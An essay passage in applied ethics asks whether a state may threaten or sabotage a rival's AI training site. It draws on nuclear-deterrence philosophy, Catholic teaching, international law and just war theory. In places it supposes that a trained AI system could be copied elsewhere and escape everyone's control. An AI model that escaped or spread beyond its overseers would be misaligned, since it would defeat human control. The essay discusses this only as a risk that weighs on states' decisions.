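Finally, A could say nothing and let B worry. Some defenders of nuclear deterrence thought the weapons' existence was enough to deter, since no enemy could be sure what their owners would do. Ramsey once defended a version of this view, arguing that an enemy would fear for its cities even if nobody intended to attack them, because weapons aimed at military forces could also destroy cities. He later gave up the idea of deliberately encouraging this fear because he came to think a government couldn't do so without meaning the threat.

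The reply about operators applies here too, at least to nuclear weapons. An enemy fears a missile because people are standing by to launch it, and those people have to be willing. But the reply doesn't apply as well to A, which has ordinary missiles and cyber units for its own defence, with crews who may never have heard of B's data centre. If A has decided not to attack the site and simply doesn't tell B, B may be deterred although nobody in A intends anything wrong. A would have to avoid hinting at an attack, however, because a hint would also be a threat.

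### What popes and bishops have taught

The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at whole cities is a crime against God and man, but the Catholic Church has taken longer to decide what this implies about deterrence. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, though not as an end in itself. The American bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance in a 1983 pastoral letter, but they also wrote that it is not acceptable to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence.

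These statements are consistent only if a state can have a nuclear deterrent without that intention, which Finnis, Boyle and Grisez deny. They point out that John Paul never explicitly called the intention to destroy cities acceptable. Grisez had argued in 1982 that Catholics couldn't escape the difficulty by calling the deterrent a lesser evil to be tolerated. A person can tolerate an evil that somebody else does, but it makes little sense for a government to say it tolerates its own policy.

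Pope Francis dropped the conditional acceptance. In November 2017 he condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and also "their very possession", and at Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. But he didn't rely only on the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He also cited the risk of an accidental detonation and the catastrophic effects that any use would have on people and the environment. Those reasons don't apply to ordinary missiles or to the tools of a cyber unit, so his teaching doesn't imply that it is wrong for A to possess the means of sabotage.

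His successor, Leo XIV, discusses both war and AI in an encyclical he signed on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. In paragraph 192, Leo writes that just war theory, the traditional set of conditions for a morally permissible war, has too often served to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated". He prefers dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, though he still accepts legitimate defence in the strictest sense. On AI in warfare, he warns that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict, and he insists that life-and-death decisions must not be left to machines.

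The paragraph on just war has drawn criticism from American conservatives. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer, argues in The Washington Stand's *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (2026) that the traditional conditions exist to make war harder to justify, and that the dangers of AI are a reason to apply them more strictly. He adds that the theory already requires states to try peaceful means first, so diplomacy is not an alternative to it. Stimson (2026) makes a similar point in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, comparing abuses of the theory to counterfeit money, which nobody treats as a reason to abolish money. Stimson agrees with the pope that leaders betray the theory when they use it to justify a policy they have already chosen.

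Neither critic mentions any passage of the encyclical on sabotaging or deterring AI projects, but Leo's remarks on war don't offer A much support. If force is legitimate only in the strictest self-defence, A has to explain how it is defending itself against a neighbour that hasn't attacked anyone. A saboteur who disables a site from another continent also never sees the faces of the people in it. Maginnis and Stimson would keep the older conditions, but those don't help A much either. Stimson notes that the Catechism requires the harm a state is resisting to be grave and certain, and the harm from B's project, though it might be extremely grave, is far from certain.

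### Threats in international law

International law has a rule that looks much like the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court said that if a particular use of force would be illegal for any reason, then threatening it, or declaring readiness to carry it out, is illegal too.

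The judges, though, were concerned with what states signal to one another rather than what leaders privately intend. A bluff can therefore be an unlawful threat, while a secret plan that nobody communicates is not a threat. Natural lawyers consider the secret plan the clearest case of wrongdoing and doubt whether the bluff is wrong.

The court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence itself. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it couldn't decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. A would no doubt claim that its own survival was at stake, but the court left the question open only for self-defence, so A would first have to show that it was defending itself.

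If A would break the Charter by firing missiles at B's site in peacetime, it also breaks the Charter by threatening to fire them. The law is less clear for milder sabotage. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack is serious enough to count as force, and a threat to corrupt a training run might fall outside Article 2(4). It could still break other rules, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs.

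### Threatening machines

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought the West could not reform its deterrent so that it threatened only military forces. To deter attacks on its own population, a state would still have to threaten the enemy's population. The weapons were also so destructive that, by official American estimates, a major attack on Soviet nuclear forces and other military and economic targets would promptly kill between 55 and 110 million people.

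A has this problem to a much lesser degree, because its threat is mainly one of denial and can work without endangering B's population.

Natural lawyers have never held that it is always wrong to destroy machines. They take property seriously but allow other needs to override it. Aquinas thought that a person in urgent need could take what belonged to someone else without being guilty of theft, and hardly anyone objects if firefighters pull down a house to keep a fire from spreading. The argument against nuclear deterrence relied mainly on the premise that the threatened act is always wrong, and that premise is missing here. The Wrongful Intentions Principle still applies, but it rules out intending to disable the site only in circumstances where disabling it would be wrong. Those circumstances depend on what A would attack and why.

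If A plans to wreck an empty building in order to stop a project that really does endanger the world, the principle gives no reason to condemn the plan. If A plans to kill B's leading scientists so that nobody can restart the work, it is planning to kill people as a means to its end. Unless those scientists have somehow lost their innocence, natural lawyers will condemn the plan and the sincere threat alike, however great the danger. The same target can also fall on either side. A might cut the power to a site because the computers need it, or because it wants the people of the nearby city to freeze until their government gives in. (The harder case, where A aims at the machines but foresees that technicians will die, depends on the doctrine of double effect.)

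Dworkin gives an example that may help A defend its threat against B's machines. Suppose a government announces that drunk drivers will have to pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents. Without the announcement, it couldn't take a drunk driver's money for this purpose, since he may not have injured anyone. But he knew the rule, he could have stayed sober, and he had no right to drive drunk, so he has no complaint when he has to pay. If B has no right to cross the line, A can make much the same argument about B's machines. A can't make it about the technicians, because most of them have no control over whether B crosses the line. Dworkin also thinks it wrong to threaten noncombatants.

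The wording of A's threat can also make its intention wrong. A has announced that it will disable the site if B crosses the line, but crossing the line is only one of the conditions for a permissible attack. The project might turn out to be harmless, or B might offer to let inspectors in. If A intends to attack anyway, its intention covers cases in which the attack would be wrong, so the intention is wrong under the principle even though the attack would be right in other cases. A can avoid this by planning to attack only if all the conditions are met. A promise from the foreign minister to respect those conditions is not enough, because the people carrying out the attack will follow their orders. If A orders them to fire without checking whether the staff have left, it intends to attack a building that may be full of people.

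## The case against the principle

Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, we judge an intention by the act the person intends. But an intention can have effects of its own, because other people may find out about it and change their behaviour. Kavka argued in his 1978 essay *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that these effects can matter enough to make it right to intend something wrong.

### The special deterrent situation

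Kavka's example is a nuclear power, N, whose rival could obliterate it. N believes that only the threat of retaliation will reliably hold the rival back, and that the rival would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. N also knows that if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would punish the guilty leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the extra fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that N would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

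He calls this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one when he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. He probably can't prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence unless he intends to harm innocent people if it happens.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. Both harms are very large, and the harm he would inflict is roughly equal to the harm of the offence, or smaller.
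4. If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the harm.

Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so a good bluff would work as well as a real intention to do harm. Kavka therefore expects few real cases in which someone has to intend the harm. Bluffing is harder for a poor liar, for someone whose opponent knows him well, and for a group that has to make its decisions together, such as a government. Kavka notes that writers on strategy often said nuclear deterrence would work only if the state really meant to retaliate.

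### Three paradoxes

Kavka needs one moral assumption, that people should do whatever has the best expected results when an enormous amount is at stake. He limits it to cases where the alternative is a disaster that involves serious injustice, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He adds the second limit so that even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong can accept the assumption.

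To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose N's rival has a 50% chance of attacking if N does not intend to retaliate, and a 1% chance if N does. The attack would kill 100 million people and the retaliation another 100 million. Forming the intention reduces the expected number of deaths from 50 million to 2 million and makes it 99% likely that nobody dies. So N ought to form the intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out.

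This is Kavka's first paradox, and it contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He admits the principle is attractive. When a man gives up a plan to commit murder, for example, we think he has corrected a moral fault. But most intentions matter mainly because they lead to the act, and a deterrent intention that works prevents the only situation in which anyone would carry it out. N wants to have the intention but doesn't want to act on it.

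The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't form this intention. He knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If he doesn't accept them as reasons for him, he isn't good, and if he accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, he isn't rational. A vengeful leader who would punish the attack however much it harmed other people could form the intention. The paradox contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

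The third paradox is that the leader may then have reason to make himself a worse person. He would have to start a process, such as re-education, that he expects will make him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. But most of us accept the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous. Kavka's argument also implies that a leader who is already vengeful may have a duty not to reform.

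Someone might object that bluffing would be easier than self-corruption. Kavka answers that the leader can bluff while he tries to corrupt himself, and that with so much at stake, even a slightly better chance of success is worth having. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity, because if the sacrifice were justified, he would still have his integrity. Kavka replies that a person can also lose his virtue without first doing anything wrong, by starting a process that later makes him worse.

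Kavka was willing to make an exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle for special deterrent situations, but he found it much harder to accept that virtue can prevent right action or that morality can require self-corruption. He ended by saying he saw no entirely satisfactory solution to the problem.

Natural lawyers can escape the paradoxes, as Kavka notes in a footnote, by holding that it is always wrong to intend or deliberately risk an inherently evil act, as well as to commit one. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez accept the ban on intending, and they could add that the third paradox supports them, because an intention that a good leader can form only by becoming a would-be murderer must be badly wrong. Kavka can reply that, in the numerical example, the leader keeps his virtue but an expected 48 million more people die, and natural lawyers have to accept those deaths.

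### The toxin puzzle

The good leader would find it hard to save his country simply by deciding to retaliate, and Kavka (1983) explains why in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

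You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you expect to change your mind once you have been paid, you don't intend to drink it. Telling yourself that you will drink it doesn't help. You could hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention, but the contract forbids such tricks.

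Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command we give ourselves. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. We can't intend something just because the intention would be useful, much as we can't believe something just because the belief would be pleasant.

N's leader has the same difficulty, but no contract stops him from getting outside help, so he can hand the decision to vengeful officers or to a machine. Dworkin thinks Lackey's argument against building such a machine begs the question against Kavka, because Kavka already accepts a small risk that N will retaliate and the machine only fixes that risk in advance.

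### If the plan was rational

The philosopher David Gauthier rejects Kavka's treatment of the toxin puzzle and would drink the toxin. In 1984 he argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he defends a similar link between intention and action.

My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. We would both do better if we harvested together. But I am about to retire to Florida, and once you have helped me I will gain nothing by helping you. If I always do what has the best consequences from that moment on, I won't help you. You can work this out, so you won't help me either, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks this shows that this way of making decisions can't be fully rational. He thinks we should judge a way of making decisions by everything it contributes to a person's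 life, including the opportunities he gets because other people can rely on him. If sincerely assuring you that I will help leaves me better off overall, it is rational for me to give that assurance and to keep it.

Gauthier treats the toxin in the same way. Suppose you could get the million only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight in the morning. You would surely agree to this. Gauthier argues that it must be better still simply to decide to drink the toxin and avoid the unpleasant night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

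Gauthier says that a rational person can't commit to an act if he expects that carrying it out would leave him worse off than making no commitment. Committing to drink the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. A nuclear threat is likely to fail it, because if deterrence breaks down, N suffers the attack and then the results of its own retaliation, which may include a second attack. As MacIntosh reads Gauthier, the 1984 theory was meant to cover both assurances and threats, while the 1994 theory covers only assurances. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh finds problems with both theories and proposes his own.

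Dworkin gives a smaller example. I have something I would sell for $100 or more, and you would pay up to $150 for it. You offer $110. My best chance of getting $125 may be to commit myself irrevocably to refusing $110. If you don't raise your offer, I have to turn down a sale that would benefit us both. Dworkin thinks that making this commitment can be rational but that refusing the sale is still irrational. He adds that failing to get a higher offer doesn't show that the commitment was a mistake, since I knew it might fail.

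Natural lawyers can agree with Gauthier that an intention and the intended act must be judged alike, but reason in the opposite direction, from the act to the intention. It would be wrong to destroy the city, so it is wrong to intend to destroy it. This seems the better direction for a moral argument. Gauthier says that his 1994 essay is about rationality, not morality, and the people in the rival's cities have the same claim not to be killed whether or not N's plan was clever.

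### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees with Kavka. Forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different actions, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. But forming the intention, even when it is right, may cause someone to retaliate, which is wrong.

Lewis considers a missile officer who protects his country by being ready to massacre innocent people. He calls the officer "benefactor and fiend in one" and sees no need for a single verdict on him, because one would matter only at a last judgment, where someone had to send the whole man to heaven or hell.

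But Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. He compares it to a story in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis says a Christian shouldn't solve this puzzle, because the Devil has no power to save anyone. Likewise, no president could know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack he would know roughly where some of the bombs had exploded, but not how many of his people would survive or what the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy hadn't yet fired, or stop the war. Despite the terrible harm, it might be the best gamble available.

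Lewis therefore thinks officers should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He says this gives "deterrence galore", since even a limited nuclear attack would be dreadful. He thinks officers who intended anything worse would be wicked and a danger to mankind, and that the country ought to remove them from their posts. He admits that there were plans for massive attacks, but says that planners draw up many options nobody intends to use, and that these plans will frighten the enemy anyway.

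Lewis reports a reply from Kavka and Kenny that a limited threat works only because a threat of all-out retaliation lies behind it. He answers that nobody could tell an attack was all-out while it was happening. That may be true of the first hour, but a government that had lost most of its cities would surely suspect that the attack was all-out.

Natural law theorists can accept Lewis's advice that officers should intend only what would be right, but they disagree with him about what would be right. Lewis thinks consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics, right as a limiting case", so he would allow a counterattack that massacred huge numbers of people if it gave the country its best chance. Finnis and his co-authors would forbid it if it aimed at those people, however useful it was. They would also deny that intending the counterattack now is separate from carrying it out later. Lewis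 can fairly reply that the officer may still change his mind. But most of us would then say that he had thought better of it, which suggests that something was already wrong with the intention.

### Risk instead of intention

McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks the principle gives a bad reason for opposing it. If the ban on wrongful intentions isn't absolute, defenders of deterrence can admit that the intention is evil and say that peace and freedom outweigh it. If the ban is absolute, keeping a successful deterrent is as wrong as using the weapons, because nothing could excuse either. McMahan finds this absurd. He doubts that the American bishops believed it, because they conditionally accepted deterrence and would never have accepted burning a city, even conditionally.

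He also describes two countries under threat from the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the natural lawyers and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate, though under pressure they might. The enemy senses their hesitation, so it is more likely to attack them. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons (5% against 1%), yet according to the argument from intention, only Sinceria is doing wrong.

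McMahan proposes another principle, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing wrong or to support a policy that risks others doing wrong in one's name. He thinks such a risk can exist even when the act would be deliberate, as when a man with a violent temper buys a gun. By this principle, citizens who support a nuclear deterrent risk having their government commit genocide on their behalf. But the principle is not absolute, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a small enough risk.

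Natural lawyers can reply that two acts may both be forbidden without exception even though one is much worse, as Dworkin's pistol example suggested. Not all of them would want to say this. McMahan quotes the theologian J. Bryan Hehir, who says that in traditional moral theology a settled intention to do evil is as culpable as doing it. Natural lawyers can also tell Incertia's leaders, as they would tell anyone else who keeps the decision open, that the leaders haven't ruled out a massacre. And they can object that McMahan's principle doesn't explain why deliberate killing is a special kind of risk. Dworkin doubts that we would accept an institution that benefited us as much as cars do but worked by killing as many people on purpose as drivers kill by accident.

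Dworkin's own view lies between the two. He agrees with natural law theorists that forming an intention is an act that we can judge like any other. A deterrent intention is peculiar because the person who forms it doesn't have to value carrying it out, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. But forming it still shows what he is prepared to do to other people.

Dworkin begins with the threat, which he thinks a state must justify to the people it endangers. He holds that bombing noncombatants is wrong because threatening them is wrong, not the other way round. The best justification he can imagine offering to Soviet citizens is that nuclear weapons prevented a conventional war in which even more of them would have died. He doubts anyone has the evidence for this. He also thinks we may expose people to danger for their own good only if they have some control over our power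 to do so. That would be a serious problem for State A, because B's technicians can't vote in A's elections.

### Character and permissibility

Some philosophers think that a person's intentions are evidence of his character but don't affect what he may do. Suppose A disables B's site on a night when it is empty, and the danger from the project justifies this. The official who gives the order might want only to end the danger, or might hate B and want to ruin its economy. We would think worse of the second official, but if the order is permissible for one, it seems permissible for the other. Scanlon's distinction between the permissibility of an act and its meaning supports this view. Consequentialists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. As Dworkin explains their view, an intention matters because of its effects and is otherwise only evidence of character.

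If this is right, Kavka's first paradox is much less strange. N's leader is permitted to form the intention because of the good it does, though only someone with a character defect could have it.

Natural lawyers would say this ignores the leader's question, which is whether he may adopt a plan to destroy a city, not what his character is like. Adopting a plan is an act. The kind of act a person performs also seems to depend sometimes on his intention. A man who promises to repay a loan but intends to keep the money commits fraud, even if he uses the same words as an honest borrower.

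The dispute is hard to settle for private thoughts, but it matters less for governments. If A intends to disable B's site, it will have given orders, chosen targets and trained crews. These actions make an attack more likely, and even someone who thinks intentions have no bearing on permissibility can ask whether A was permitted to take them.

### Whether sabotage is paradoxical

Lewis observes that there is no paradox if retaliation would serve some real purpose. But Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes an influential position among nuclear strategists in the 1950s whose supporters conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational. They then had to explain how a state could defend itself by threatening one.

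A's threat, by contrast, is mainly one of denial, so A's reason for making the threat is also a reason to carry it out, as long as B's system isn't finished. Similarly, if Kavka's billionaire had offered you a million dollars for intending to take a medicine you would need tomorrow anyway, you would have no trouble forming that intention.

The other two paradoxes also disappear. An official in A doesn't have to be vengeful or irrational to intend the attack, so a good person can intend it without corrupting himself first. A also may not meet Kavka's definition of a special deterrent situation because the definition requires an intention to harm innocent people, and an attack on an empty building might harm nobody.

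A's threat could even pass Gauthier's 1994 test, because A may be better off disabling the site than if it had never made the threat and B had finished its system. But Gauthier's theory is meant to explain how it can be rational to do something that no longer benefits you. A doesn't need that theory, because the sabotage would still benefit A.

However, a useful attack can still be wrong. In Kavka's case, N's retaliation would have kept a criminal government from dominating the world, but it would have been wrong because it would have killed too many innocent people. Similarly, A's attack might stop the project but still be wrong, because it would kill hundreds of technicians or because B might respond with nuclear weapons. If the threat were still very likely to work, A would face much the same dilemma as N. So a threat of denial avoids the paradox only when it would be right to carry it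 out.

When A threatens to disable the site if B crosses the line, it also gives an implicit assurance that it will leave the site alone if B doesn't. N can easily keep its side of such a bargain, because it has no wish to destroy cities. But A might benefit from wrecking a site that was just short of the line. Like Gauthier's farmer, A would have to keep its word after B had done its part, when breaking it would be more convenient.

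### Where the paradox returns

The paradox can return if A threatens something unrelated to the project, such as B's ports. A might carry out the threat in the hope that the loss would persuade B to stop, or to protect its own reputation, and Lewis accepts that retaliation can serve a purpose if a state has staked its reputation on it. But both purposes depend on hurting people who have nothing to do with the project. If hurting them would be wrong, A has formed an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Natural law theorists will condemn the intention as well, while Kavka could defend forming it if doing so was likely to prevent a great enough disaster and nothing milder would work.

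The same difficulty arises if B can quickly rebuild. B might have a saved copy of its partly trained system and enough chips elsewhere to resume the work within weeks. A short delay may be worth something if A uses it to bring B to negotiations. Otherwise, A would have destroyed expensive buildings, and possibly killed people, without reducing the danger. A could plan to attack again each time B rebuilt, but it would then have to justify the whole campaign, not only the first strike.

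The AI case is most like the nuclear one if B has already finished its system. B can copy a trained system to other places, so destroying the building might not destroy the system. If A fears that the system will escape everyone's control, and it already has, attacking the training site may achieve nothing. If A fears domination, an attack may still be of some use, because B needs chips to run the system and could do less with fewer of them.

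A's officials would probably not know whether B had finished or where the copies were. Lewis might say that an attack could then be a reasonable gamble. But in his example the president's country has just suffered a nuclear attack, while A has suffered nothing yet and may have time to find out more. The less A knows about what an attack would achieve, the harder it is to justify killing anyone in it.

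A can reduce this last problem by drawing its red line early, so that it can still stop B after B crosses the line. But an early line also forbids legitimate research, as we saw before. A later line leaves B more freedom, with the risk that A will discover the crossing too late for sabotage to help.

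## Whether the sabotage itself could be justified

The Wrongful Intentions Principle applies to A's plan only if carrying it out would be wrong, so it matters whether A would be justified in disabling B's site. Philosophers usually address such questions with just war theory, which traditionally allows few reasons for going to war. *Just War Theory* lists them as defending one's own country, defending another country, and averting crimes that shock the conscience of mankind. B has neither attacked anyone nor committed such a crime. A therefore has to argue that it would be defending itself, or everyone, against something that hasn't happened yet.

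A covert cyberattack is not a war, and A needs less justification for it than for a missile strike because it does less harm. But A must still justify damaging B at all, since the two are at peace.

### Attacking first

A pre-emptive attack forestalls an attack that is imminent, as when the enemy's bombers are already on the runway. A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that lawyers disagree about whether the United Nations Charter permits pre-emption, but that nobody seriously doubts that preventive war is illegal. The American government blurred the distinction in 2002, when it claimed a right to act "preemptively" even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. McMahan thinks the government was claiming a right to preventive war under a more respectable name.

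The usual legal test for pre-emption comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the Caroline, a steamboat that had been carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even then the force must not be unreasonable or excessive.

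A can't pass this test. It has chosen a red line, announced it and watched B's site for months, so it has had plenty of time to deliberate.

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks Webster's test is too strict. He would let a state attack first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. In the three weeks before it, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. He concludes that Israel was entitled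 to strike.

A may be able to show that waiting is dangerous, but B's data centre is poor evidence of an intention to injure anyone. Walzer does not count boasting by political leaders as a threat in itself, and he counts the preparations typical of an arms race as one only if they break a limit that the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. A would have a much better case if B had signed a treaty against such projects, but B has ignored only a limit that A set on its own.

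A might reply that the time of B's attack doesn't matter if A has to act now to prevent it. *Just Strike* (Huntsman 2018), a thesis by an American air force officer, defends a view like this. Huntsman thinks a threat is imminent when the defender's decision can't wait any longer, even if the attack would come much later. For example, B's system might be a year from completion, but this week might be A's last chance to stop it. However, Huntsman also requires the commander to have good reason to believe that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, and the fact that A is running out of time isn't a reason to believe that about B.

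### What would happen if everyone did it

Even if preventive attacks are sometimes right, letting states decide when may be dangerous. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, develops an argument by the strategist Thomas Schelling about two rivals, A and B. If neither side ever attacks first, each can safely wait, and because each knows that the other can safely wait, each is safer still. Once both believe that preventive attacks are allowed, A has to worry that B will attack out of fear of A. Each might then attack to stop the other from attacking, and both would be acting in self-defence.

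This argument applies closely to an AI race. If one developer is justified in wrecking a rival's site because of what the rival might do with its system, the same reasoning justifies the rival in wrecking theirs, and each has an incentive to strike first.

The legal philosopher David Luban shares much of this worry. *Preventive War*, first published in 2004, asks which rule would have the best results if states generally followed it. Luban rejects a general permission because it would make wars too frequent and too routine. But he defends a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states, by which he means, roughly, militaristic states that have a record of violence and are acquiring the means for more. He excludes threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living and threats whose gravity doesn't depend on the deliberate acts of the state to be attacked.

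Being good at AI doesn't make B a rogue state. Shue also thinks Schelling's argument fails for a certain kind of terrorist, who will try to kill you whether or not you attack them. A government that is building AI partly because it fears A is different, because it would have less reason to hurry if A left it alone.

In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaufman thinks preventive war can be morally right if it is necessary and proportionate, but that under the UN Charter only the Security Council may authorise it. China and the United States can each veto the Security Council's decisions, so either is unlikely to get authorisation to act against the other.

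### Liability before an attack

The case against prevention so far has mainly concerned its results. McMahan thinks this case leaves out the people who are attacked. If they have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed, an attack wrongs them even if it makes the world safer. Philosophers use the term "liable" for people who have lost that right through their own conduct.

McMahan imagines a test that finds a rare combination of genes in a five-year-old boy. More than 99% of people with these genes become serial killers, and no treatment works. The boy torments animals but hasn't committed any crime. McMahan says it may be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, but as a quarantine, not a punishment. It would be unjust to the boy, and we would owe him compensation that we don't owe a convicted murderer, such as trying to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

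In another case, you know that you will be completely paralysed in a week. An old enemy has told you that he will kill you when you are helpless, and you have found his plans in his diary. The police don't believe you and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill this man now without wronging him. Unlike the boy, he has planned your murder. McMahan would say the same if the man had only formed the intention, without making plans, provided you were certain of it.

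An earlier offence can also make someone liable. McMahan describes a violent, jealous man who holds his wife captive two days before he is due to go overseas. She reasonably believes that he will kill her before he leaves. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but the captivity is part of what puts her life in danger, and McMahan thinks she may respond to the captivity and the threat together. If he were also cheating on his taxes, it would make no difference, because that has nothing to do with the threat to her.

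On the traditional view of just war, which Walzer shares in this respect, soldiers lose their immunity only by actively posing a threat. McMahan argues that this view can never permit preventive war, because nobody is posing a threat yet. He thinks people lose immunity by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, which they can be before it materialises. McMahan is a revisionist about just war, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most revisionists would leave the laws of war much as they are, for practical reasons. They could think that A was morally entitled to attack and still want the law to forbid it.

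McMahan himself believes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice. The people who die in one are mostly soldiers who know nothing of the planned aggression, and usually not the leaders who planned it. Some of those soldiers would have left the army before anyone carried out the plan.

### If A fears domination

Suppose A believes that B will use its AI to dominate A. If A's spies find B's plan to disarm A as soon as the system is ready, B's leaders are like the enemy with the diary, and they are liable to lose at least the machines they need for the plan. But an unwelcome loss of influence is not enough to justify force. Walzer says that aggression is wrong because it forces people to fight and die for the state that protects their common life. If B's companies merely put A's companies out of business, nobody in A is forced to fight.

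A is more likely to find no plan at all. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure countries that fear being "trampled", meaning that it would use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a government's aims can change. Officials who don't want to trample anyone today might want to once they could do it easily, and other officials might replace them. This gives A a sensible reason to fear B, but it also puts B's present leaders in the position of the five-year-old boy, since they haven't yet formed the intention that A fears.

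A could answer that nobody has a right to sole control of superintelligence, so B is already doing wrong by seeking it. B's project would then resemble the captivity in McMahan's example, an offence that contributes to a greater danger. McMahan similarly says that if Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the ceasefire it accepted in 1991, and this might have made it liable to preventive action. But B hasn't accepted any such terms, and it may only be trying to keep up with A.

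The case for sabotage also depends on how likely domination is. Patell and Guest list three things a worried government might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the rival is on course to get it, and that the rival would use it to dominate others. If A gives the first even odds, and gives each of the others even odds assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that B will dominate A is one in eight. That is frightening, but an attack on these terms would be a mistake seven times out of eight. McMahan is sceptical that anyone can predict what a state will do, and suggests checking how many predictions about states in last month's newspapers were right.

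Waiting might be fatal if B's advantage would be complete and permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect advanced AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If he is right, a nuclear-armed A could let B finish and still deter B from conquering it. A country without nuclear weapons would have more reason to think this was its last chance, though it would also have more to fear from B's retaliation.

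### If A fears recklessness

If the danger is that B will lose control of its system, B is already running the risk, so A doesn't need to predict that B will decide to attack. Similarly, if a landowner lights a bonfire beside a dry forest in a high wind, the villagers on the other side of the forest may put it out before it reaches the trees, even though he means them no harm and the fire might not spread.

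This makes it easier to show that B is liable. In McMahan's terms, B's leaders are morally responsible for a threat to people who haven't consented to it, and the training run is both their wrong and the cause of the harm that may follow. It is less clear that Luban's exception would apply. B starts the training deliberately, but a disaster would be an accident, and Luban excludes dangers whose gravity doesn't depend on what the other state deliberately does. He needs some such limit, because otherwise a state could justify attacking a neighbour over a badly run chemical plant. An accident that might kill everyone seems a better reason for an exception than a chemical leak, if the danger is real.

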